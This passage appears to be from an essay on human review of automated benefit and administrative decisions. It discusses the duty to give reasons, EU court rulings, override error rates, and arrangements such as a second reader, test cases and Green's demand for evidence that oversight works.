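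Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, a decision must always rest on sound reasons, and the authority must normally state them when it announces the decision. It can leave them out if it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, but it must supply them if someone affected asks in time.

The duty to give reasons makes an authority check its own reasoning, because a gap is easier to miss in one's head than on paper. It also shows the person affected what he would have to dispute, and it lets a court see whether the official applied the right rule to the facts. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, call detailed reasons, especially about the data used, a precondition for any kind of human review. They worry about the official who pushes the final button after a largely automated procedure and has no practical way to double-check the result. That official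 signs too easily, but the allowance caseworker would cite the duty to give reasons as her ground for not signing.

A Dutch advisory opinion comes close to her defence. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes it from a 2020 judgment of the Hague District Court. According to the opinion, some algorithms predict the outcome of court cases fairly accurately, but not based on the merits. The user of a self-learning system doesn't understand why it finds a link, so an authority that relies even partly on such a system can't properly justify its decisions.

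If so, the agency should not be using its system for refusals or grants. But that doesn't make every decision made with the system's help unlawful. Galetta and Hofmann point out that a legal problem with a system need not be a legal problem with an individual decision.

### Air passengers and unexplained matches

In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) ruled on a directive under which national units screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism or serious crime. The units compare the data with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria. The Court interpreted "pre-determined" to exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

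The Court added that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque program had flagged a passenger. Individual review of the match could then become pointless, and the passenger might lose his right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

Officials must review every match by non-automated means. If they find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, they must not pass the match on, even if the passenger is in fact a trafficker. The law therefore allows some correct matches to be lost. The authorities that receive matches can't take an adverse decision based on the automated result alone, and where appropriate they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to that result.

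This is probably the best legal support for the allowance caseworker, but it is limited. A passenger whose match is dropped faces no further action, whereas the man with the back injury lost an allowance. The Court was setting out what officials need before they act against someone, and these passages don't deal with outputs in a person's favour. The Court also noted a "fairly substantial number" of false matches, and the more often outputs are wrong, the less an agency loses by dropping those that nobody can justify.

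Reviewers also may not simply follow their impressions, including when they drop a match. Under the Court's ruling, member states must give them clear rules and objective criteria, the units must document both the human review and the automated processing, and the authorities must make sure that both are lawful.

The judgment leaves open how to treat a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed until it is retrained. The allowance system may be such a model, in which case it wouldn't change its own criteria but would be just as opaque. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the passage is rather ambiguous and allows machine learning for setting the criteria only under very strict conditions. According to another commentary there, the exact scope of the ban is debatable, but the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention. The Court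 was interpreting a directive on passenger data, so a benefits agency can't read its own duties straight from the judgment.

### The refused phone contract

The later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union was asked what the agency had to tell her. The agency had said that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

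An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored needed at least her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can express her view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, which rules out both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency can't use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. If it claims a trade secret,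 it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The Court also suggested that, for a profile like hers, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. No single item decided the allowance recommendation, so an explanation of this kind would have to cover changes to several items at once. One example might be that the system would have recommended refusal if the man had changed jobs every year and lived two hours from the nearest clinic. He and the caseworker would then know something about which facts affected the recommendation, but not whether the system was right to use them, or whether a 70 per cent chance is a "reasonable prospect" in law.

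The judgment does not cover what a reviewing caseworker must understand. The right belongs to the person concerned, and the organisation must satisfy it. But it would be odd for an agency to prepare an explanation that an applicant can follow and not show it to the official handling the case.

The Court was also dealing with solely automated decisions, which can include a score that largely settles what someone else decides. If a caseworker decides for herself, the ordinary duty to give reasons applies, and her reasons must show why the decision is right under the law. An explanation of the software, by contrast, must accurately describe what the software did.

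### The argument from reasons

The caseworker's defence can be set out in five steps.

1. An official may issue a decision only if she can give adequate reasons for it.
2. The caseworker cannot say how the system arrived at the grant.
3. So she cannot give adequate reasons for the grant.
4. So she may not issue it, even if it is correct.
5. So she must refuse.

One reply is that people don't meet this standard either, because they often compose their reasons afterwards. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. Similarly, a caseworker may write "patchy employment record" when the file she read just before really influenced her decision.

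The duty to give reasons still serves a purpose when an official starts from an impression and looks for reasons afterwards. A court that reviews a refusal mainly asks whether the stated reasons support it, and they can do so even if something else first prompted the refusal. The case is different if the official was secretly motivated by something unlawful, such as the applicant's nationality. The same tolerance should apply to a grant. If an official may start from an impression, she may also start from an automated recommendation, as long as the reasons she finds are good ones.

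The weakest point in the argument is the step from "I can't say how the system got there" to "I can't give reasons for the grant". The law requires the caseworker to say why the man is entitled to the allowance. She could have made that case from facts in the file, such as his nine years in one job, without tracing how the system reached its score, but she was looking for a single fact that explained the recommendation.

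The philosopher Scott Robbins defends a similar distinction in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its context and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. On this view, a decision to refuse an allowance needs an explanation whether a person or a program made it. A decision to grant one probably needs less explanation, since it can do less harm.

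Robbins's "catch" is that an explanation from an AI system is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and if we know that, we could write ordinary software to apply them and wouldn't need machine learning. This seems too quick, because a caseworker may know that job history and medical outlook are relevant and that nationality isn't, without knowing how much each relevant fact should count. The agency might reasonably use a learned model to weigh the facts and still want to check which facts it uses.

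Discrimination can go unnoticed even when every decision comes with good reasons. Suppose the system refuses foreign applicants with middling medical reports and approves citizens with the same reports. A caseworker could write a respectable justification for each refusal, and no single file would reveal the discrimination. Somebody has to compare many outputs to find it. That is a good reason to examine the model, but this is a job for an auditor rather than a caseworker with one file.

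The problem is harder if the allowance caseworker thinks the case for granting is weak, because an official shouldn't sign reasons that she considers bad. She might instead cite the system's record, writing that a well-tested system puts the man's prospects at 70 per cent and that the agency's policy treats this as sufficient. Officials already rely on medical findings that they couldn't reproduce, but a doctor can answer questions about her finding and is responsible for it. The Dutch advisory opinion also suggests that some lawyers wouldn't accept a statistical record as a substitute for the merits.

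A statistical pattern is much easier to accept as a reason for a grant than for a refusal. A man told "people with your data usually don't return to work" can hardly contest this, except by showing that the data are wrong, but if he gets the allowance, he has nothing to contest. German law excuses an authority from stating reasons when it gives an applicant what he asked for and doesn't interfere with anyone else's rights.

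Grants still need some basis, because they cost public money and the agency should treat like cases alike. A decision can also favour one person at another's expense. If the programme has one place left, giving it to the man means refusing someone else, who may reasonably ask why. Closing a report of child neglect favours the parents but may not favour the child.

### Refusing needs reasons too

Even if the caseworker couldn't justify the grant, it wouldn't follow that she should refuse. Refusing is also a decision that needs reasons, and she may not yet be able to justify either one.

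Applicants often have to prove their entitlement, and the agency refuses when the proof is missing, but this rule applies only to what remains unclear after a proper inquiry. German authorities must investigate the facts themselves and take account of those that help the applicant, and Dutch authorities must gather the necessary information before they decide. The allowance caseworker could not rely on the rule, because she had read the file but asked nobody anything. The recommendation was unclear to her, and the man had no duty to prove how the agency's software worked.

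*Setting an output aside* means giving it no weight as a reason for the decision. *Deciding the opposite* means replacing a grant with a refusal, or a refusal with a grant. A caseworker can set an output aside without deciding the opposite. For example, she might ignore a recommendation to grant an allowance, reread the file and grant the allowance for her own reasons. The correct decision then stands, and she has not overridden it.

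In an earlier example, the caseworker couldn't follow 315 of 1,000 outputs, and 285 of those 315 were correct. If she keeps them all, 30 decisions are wrong. If she reverses them all, 285 are wrong. If she sets them all aside and decides afresh, and is right in 80 per cent of these files, 63 are wrong. That is about twice as many errors as if she kept the outputs, but far fewer than if she reversed them.

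The 80 per cent figure is optimistic, though. Some outputs baffle the caseworker because she would have decided otherwise, and when she decides those files afresh, she reaches the same answer as before. This happened with the allowance, where rereading the same papers would probably have led her to the same refusal.

She therefore needed new information from the man or his doctor. Their answers might have given her reasons for a grant she believed in or a refusal she could defend. Because the man had no income and an inquiry would take time, she should have asked only questions that could change her mind. If the answers didn't help, she could have referred the file to a colleague who knew the system better.

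If the caseworker still wanted to refuse, she should have explained why she disagreed with the recommendation. Dutch authorities must do this when they depart from advice that a statute required them to get. Software isn't an adviser in that sense, but the same requirement makes sense here. She had reasons for calling the file weak but none for thinking the system had assessed it wrongly.

### When setting aside is a fault and when it is a duty

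A caseworker has a duty to set aside an adverse output if neither the file nor a reasonable inquiry provides grounds that the affected person can contest. Suppose the system correctly recommends ending a claimant's allowance, but the caseworker checks the file, makes inquiries and finds nothing to suggest that the claimant no longer meets the conditions. The caseworker can't send a letter saying only that the computer advised it, so the allowance should continue.

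A correct decision may properly be set aside for lack of reasons because the duty to give reasons protects a person's chance to answer the case against them, and they need that chance most when the system is wrong about them. Upholding unexplained decisions might lead to fewer errors, since a well-tested system is probably right even when its output is baffling. Setting them aside means that some people will keep money they aren't entitled to.

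The caseworker must also set an output aside, whether it is favourable or unfavourable, if she knows that it rests on an unlawful ground or false data. She should then decide on the lawful grounds and the correct facts, and may well reach the same result.

The allowance case is different because the output favoured the man, no other applicant lost by it, and the file contained material that could have justified it. The caseworker was entitled to doubt the recommendation and to leave it out of her reasoning, but she was wrong to treat the missing explanation as evidence against him and to refuse the allowance before asking him anything.

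If the caseworker had asked the man and his doctor, received discouraging answers from both, and refused with full reasons, the override might still have been wrongful because the output was correct, but it would be hard to call it a fault. If a deadline had left her no time to ask anyone, she should have signed the grant and recorded the tested estimate as its basis, provided the law let her rely on it.

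## Ways to arrange review so that fewer correct decisions are lost

The allowance caseworker had a file and a recommendation, and chose whether to grant or refuse the allowance. An agency could organise her work differently, but most alternatives affect both how many errors she catches and how many correct decisions she overturns.

In the earlier example, the system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The caseworker corrects 20 of those errors but overturns 38 correct decisions, which leaves 68 wrong. If the agency only makes overriding more tedious, and she makes half as many overrides of each kind, she corrects 10 errors and overturns 19 correct decisions, which leaves 59 wrong. Discouraging her further in the same way can bring the number closer to 50 but not below it. To do better than the software alone, an arrangement has to prevent a larger share of wrongful overrides than of justified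 ones, or help her find more errors.

### Deciding before she sees the output

The caseworker could read the file and record her own decision before she sees the system's. The EDPS suggests this for work that isn't urgent, partly because it helps an agency detect automation bias. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the decisions they made with an algorithm. The caseworker's detection rate should rise because she forms a view before the output can influence it.

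The wrongful-override rate may also rise, because agreeing with the system can now mean that the caseworker abandons a decision she has put in writing. In four of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, clinicians who made their own diagnosis first still ended up less accurate than the AI. In the earlier example, the caseworker disagreed with the system on 230 of 1,000 files and was right on only 40 of those 230. If she keeps her own answer in half of the 230, whether or not it is right, she corrects 20 errors and overturns 95 correct decisions.

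An agency can still learn from the caseworker's early decisions without giving them priority. It only needs to compare a sample of them with audited files to find out where she does better than the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, which would help them keep the skills that Bainbridge feared they would lose.

### Checking the data and looking for exceptions

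The agency could ask the caseworker whether the data are correct, whether a decisive fact is missing, and whether the applicant belongs to a group for which the system often fails, rather than whether the output is right. She would override the decision only if one of her answers gave her a reason to. If she found a false entry, she would correct it and run the system again rather than use the error as a reason to decide the whole case herself.

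This should greatly reduce wrongful overrides, because the caseworker can no longer override a decision just because she can't see the reason for it. How many errors she detects depends on where they come from. Suppose that 20 of the 50 errors come from false or missing data, that she finds 15 of them, and that she wrongly sees such a problem in 5 of the 950 correct cases. That leaves 40 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the software alone, even though she detects only 30 per cent of the errors.

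People are good at some of these checks. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an algorithm flags an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud, but a person quickly sees that somebody misplaced a comma.

But the caseworker must also be able to get the entry changed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reprimanded the Home Office over a border control system in which staff could no longer amend records themselves and had no proper way to report mistakes. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff sent 87 correction requests in the first ten days to a team that couldn't act on them. The Home Office then set up a temporary reporting system, through which staff raised more than 6,500 incidents, and by March 2026 it had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. The case concerned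 border checks, but a benefits caseworker who couldn't get data corrected would have the same problem.

An experienced official may notice something that nobody thought to include in a fixed list of questions. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants reviewers to have room to add factors they consider relevant, and without it the decision may still count as solely automated. The agency could therefore let her raise any other concern, provided she names a fact and says why it matters. She may need to contact the applicant to establish that fact, and people can find requests for more information unpleasant.

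### Reasons for disagreeing

Many agencies require staff to give written reasons when they override the output. This may expose a weak override before it takes effect, but it also makes every override more work, so staff may correct fewer wrong outputs as well as overturn fewer correct ones. Green lists written justification and a supervisor's approval among the measures that agencies already use and researchers still need to evaluate.

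If caseworkers have to explain themselves only when they disagree with an automated decision, approving it becomes the easier option. An adviser whom the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes from earlier research said that a trainer in Poland warned staff not to correct people's profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

The campaign group Privacy International has made a similar complaint about IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), a Home Office tool that recommends migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement. The group feared that officials would rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations because accepting one is "so much easier" than examining it critically and rejecting it (The Justice Gap, *Migrants’ rights campaigners call for end to use of ‘robo-caseworker’ AI tool*). In August 2025 it complained to the ICO, alleging that "design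 nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny (Computer Weekly, *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*). The Home Office says that AI doesn't replace human decisions (UA.News, *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*).

Asking for reasons in every case would remove the difference in effort, but it might have hurt the claim of the man with the back injury, because the caseworker could easily have explained why his file looked weak but had no reason ready for granting the allowance.

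It would be better to require reasons for every decision *against the person concerned*, whether or not the caseworker agrees with the system. An official who accepts a recommendation to detain a migrant would have to justify it, and so would a caseworker who overrides a recommended grant. Caseworkers should then catch more of the system's wrong adverse recommendations and override fewer of its correct favourable ones. More wrong grants would stand, which is acceptable if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant.

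The wording of the form matters too. The question "Why are you refusing?" encourages the caseworker to summarise the file. If the allowance caseworker had been asked "What did the system get wrong, or not know?", she would have seen that she had no answer.

### A second reader

A second official can check the first one's work either by reviewing her decision or by judging the same case independently. The EDPS calls these the sequential and parallel forms of the *four-eyes principle*. The effect depends on what happens when the two officials disagree. Suppose both detect 40 per cent of errors and wrongly override 4 per cent of correct outputs, and their judgements are independent:

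| Who can override | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Either of two | 32 | 74 | 92 |
| Only both together | 8 | 2 | 44 |

Requiring both readers to agree also adds little work, because the second reader needs to see only the 58 files where the first wants to override the decision.

Real colleagues are unlikely to judge so independently, because a file that looks weak to one will often look weak to the other. If the second reader confirms three quarters of the justified overrides and half of the wrongful ones, together they correct 15 errors and overturn 19 correct decisions. That leaves 54 wrong decisions, much better than 68 but still worse than the software alone.

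The second reader might also simply trust her colleague or the computer. To prevent this, the agency could show her the file with two unlabelled proposals, one to grant and one to refuse, and ask her to choose. A second reading also delays the decision, which matters to a man without an income. The agency could limit the delay by requiring a second reader only when the first wants to turn a grant into a refusal, and by setting a short deadline after which the grant goes out.

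### Colleagues who know the model

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that one person may not be able to specialise in both the decision and the technology. It suggests a *team in the loop*, in which officials who decide about people work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. Such a colleague could have told the allowance caseworker that the model had already counted the gaps in the man's employment, and that it performed well in tests on people who had always been employees but might be less reliable for former shopkeepers.

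This could improve both rates, because the caseworker would learn which doubts deserve attention. But the improvement is plausible rather than measured, and the specialist can't make the model simpler. She may also defend a system she helped build, and the caseworker may feel unable to argue with her. To reduce this risk, the agency could have the specialist answer questions about the model's data and test results, leave the decision to the caseworker, and have someone other than the system's owner supervise the specialist.

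### Review only on appeal

An agency could also let the software decide and have a person review only the cases that somebody appeals, much as higher courts do. The reviewer then has more time for each case, and the person who appeals often brings facts that the system lacked. Nobody would have appealed against the rehabilitation allowance, so the man would have received it.

Suppose the 1,000 decisions are 600 grants and 400 refusals, and 5 per cent of each are wrong. Of the 20 people wrongly refused, 10 appeal, and the reviewer finds for 8 of those 10. A tenth of the 380 people correctly refused also appeal, and she wrongly finds for 4. This leaves 46 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the software alone. She corrects only 16 per cent of all errors but overturns 0.4 per cent of the correct decisions, because wrong refusals make up a much larger share of appeals than of a random sample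 of decisions.

The average doesn't show who bears the remaining errors. Twelve people entitled to the allowance still don't have it, and ten of them never appealed. Green's objection that review on request burdens those least able to use it applies to those ten. Internal review may also work badly for people who do ask for it. In British immigration decisions, administrative review replaced many rights of appeal to a tribunal. Ten years later, the UK's immigration inspector (ICIBI) reported in *An inspection of administrative reviews* that it was "a long way from working in the way that was intended". That inspection wasn't about automated decisions, but an agency that relies on appeals would depend on the same kind of internal review.

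An agency could keep the advantages by issuing grants immediately and sending some refusals, such as those with estimates just below the threshold, to a reviewer without waiting for an appeal. It would still need a law that permits solely automated decisions.

### Limits on overrides

Agencies can limit how far a reviewer may depart from the system's output. If a caseworker can only grant or refuse, and the law requires a 50 per cent chance of working again, the agency might let her decide alone when the estimate is between 40 and 60 per cent and require a documented exception outside that range. She could not then have refused a man at 70 per cent just because his file looked weak. The limit would also stop her from acting on a sound hunch about someone at 70 per cent, so it makes sense only if tests show that the estimates are reliable.

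A limit on how often the caseworker may override is cruder. If she may override 2 per cent of outputs, she can override 20 in 1,000 cases. If she chooses them no better than before, about 7 of those overrides will be right and 13 wrong. An applicant with a decisive new medical report could be turned away because the caseworker had already used all her overrides for the month.

A cap on overrides doesn't guarantee that the agency gets the results it wants, either. Leaders may choose an algorithm to serve social goals, but other officials make the final decisions. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) use a standard machine-learning dataset to show that these officials can significantly affect those goals even if they may change only a limited number of recommendations. For example, an agency may want more single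 parents in retraining, and its system may recommend 25 of them. A caseworker allowed 20 overrides could use them all to refuse single parents, leaving only five.

Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore suggest that leaders take reviewers' behaviour into account when they choose the algorithm. If they can't predict it, they could prepare for the worst. Let $\Pi(A)$ be all the patterns of final decisions that reviewers could produce with algorithm $A$, and let $F(\pi)$ measure how well a pattern $\pi$ serves the goals. The cautious choice is

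$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi),$$

the algorithm whose worst possible result after review is the best. They also say that officials need to know the goals. An official who could predict perfectly who will find work might still choose the wrong people if nobody had told her that the agency also wanted to help a particular group.

A cap on overrides works better as a signal to investigate than as a hard limit. A caseworker whose override rate passes 2 per cent could go on overriding while someone examines her files, and the examiner might find a fault in the automated system rather than in her work.

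### Test cases and feedback

Airports check whether security staff are paying attention by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. According to the EDPS, each screener learns immediately from this technique, called Threat Image Projection, what she found and what she missed. An agency could similarly mix invented applications, or old ones that a panel of experts has decided, into a caseworker's ordinary work.

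An agency that plants errors to test caseworkers should also plant correct outputs that look strange, because planting only errors would reward suspicion. Using both lets the agency measure how often caseworkers catch errors and how often they reject correct outputs, and caseworkers can learn which of their doubts were mistaken. Staff should know that the tests include both kinds of case, and the tests should be rare, since Bainbridge warned that artificial failures can destroy trust in a system.

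An office can learn something useful about its procedure from these tests long before it has enough results to rank its staff fairly. If a caseworker wrongly overrides 4 of 100 correct test outputs, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. If the office as a whole wrongly overrides 16 of 400, the range narrows to about 2 to 6 per cent.

Feedback on real overrides would be more relevant than feedback on test cases, but it would mostly concern people whom the caseworkers should have refused, because outcomes are usually known only for people who were approved (the selective labels problem). A panel could correct for this by deciding a random sample of files again without seeing what the caseworker did. The sample should include both automated decisions that caseworkers overrode and ones they accepted.

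The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends feedback on accuracy but warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It also says reviewers shouldn't be punished for mistakes. If an agency used the monitoring results to discipline reviewers, they would probably make fewer overrides, right or wrong, as in Poland.

### Green's demand for proof

Few of these arrangements are backed by good evidence from benefits offices. Green would require agencies to provide such evidence. He argues that they should presume a proposed form of oversight to be ineffective until they can show that it works, because most research suggests that people oversee algorithms badly.

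His proposal has two stages. The agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green mentions police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous tests:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
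|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, mainly or alone | People decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, mainly or alone |

If people will work with an algorithm, the agency must also test how they perform together, since a good official using a good algorithm may still make bad decisions. Green suggests starting with quick laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then running experiments with the officials who will use the algorithm, and continuing to monitor results after the launch. In Green's second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval for surveillance technology.

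The proposal also moves the blame to the people who chose the system. After a false facial recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks leaders who adopt such a tool without evidence that staff can oversee it shouldn't be able to blame the staff when they fail to do so.

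The EDPS takes a related idea from Laux called *institutionalised distrust*, which means assuming that reviewers may be mistaken or biased and building safeguards around them. These safeguards include rotating supervisory roles, involving several people in decisions, and publishing tests of how well the oversight works.

Under Green's approach, the caseworker might still have refused the man the allowance. If "a reasonable prospect of working again" calls for individual judgement, Green's default is that people decide without an algorithm unless research shows that it helps them. The caseworker would then have refused the man without seeing a recommendation to grant. If the law treated a 50 per cent chance of working again as sufficient, the decision would be mostly a matter of prediction, and the trustworthy system would largely decide. Green writes that too much human involvement could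 make such decisions worse. The agency would therefore first have to settle what the legal test means.

### Why individual review should remain

Green says that the answer is "certainly not" simply to remove human oversight, even if reviewers do so much harm and the agency has tested its system thoroughly. Tests measure how a system performs on many people. They can't reveal that a surgeon's letter about a particular applicant arrived this morning, or that a data feed broke after the tests ended.

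Auditing samples of decisions is not enough, because someone has to be able to stop a wrong decision in an individual case. The EDPS notes that these audits usually come after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices.

The people affected may also want a human involved. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about an imaginary city that searches for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a person and an algorithm together were more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in how fair people considered the two arrangements. These findings are all about people's opinions of decision-makers, and a reviewer who reassures people can still make decisions worse.

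These arguments support having somebody who can listen, correct the data and stop an obvious mistake, but they don't require that person to decide every file again and prefer their own answer.

### Two procedures for the same file

Suppose the allowance caseworker has to decide before she sees the output. She reads the middling medical report and the patchy employment record, writes "refuse", and then sees that the system recommends a grant. The recommendation doesn't show her what she has misjudged, and to accept it she must reverse her recorded decision. She probably refuses, and the man loses the allowance as before. Sending disagreements to a second reader might prevent this, but only if that colleague sees more in the file than she did.

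Suppose instead that she has to check the data and look for exceptions. She confirms the nine-year job, the sick notes and the date of the first treatment, and finds no decisive fact that the system lacked. The man has always been an employee, and in tests the system was wrong about only 2 per cent of such applicants. She still thinks the file looks weak, but that isn't a ground for an override, so she signs the grant.

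The second procedure would also have let a wrong grant through if the data were correct but the model had given a long-held job too much weight for someone with his injury. The caseworker who decided first might have caught that error.
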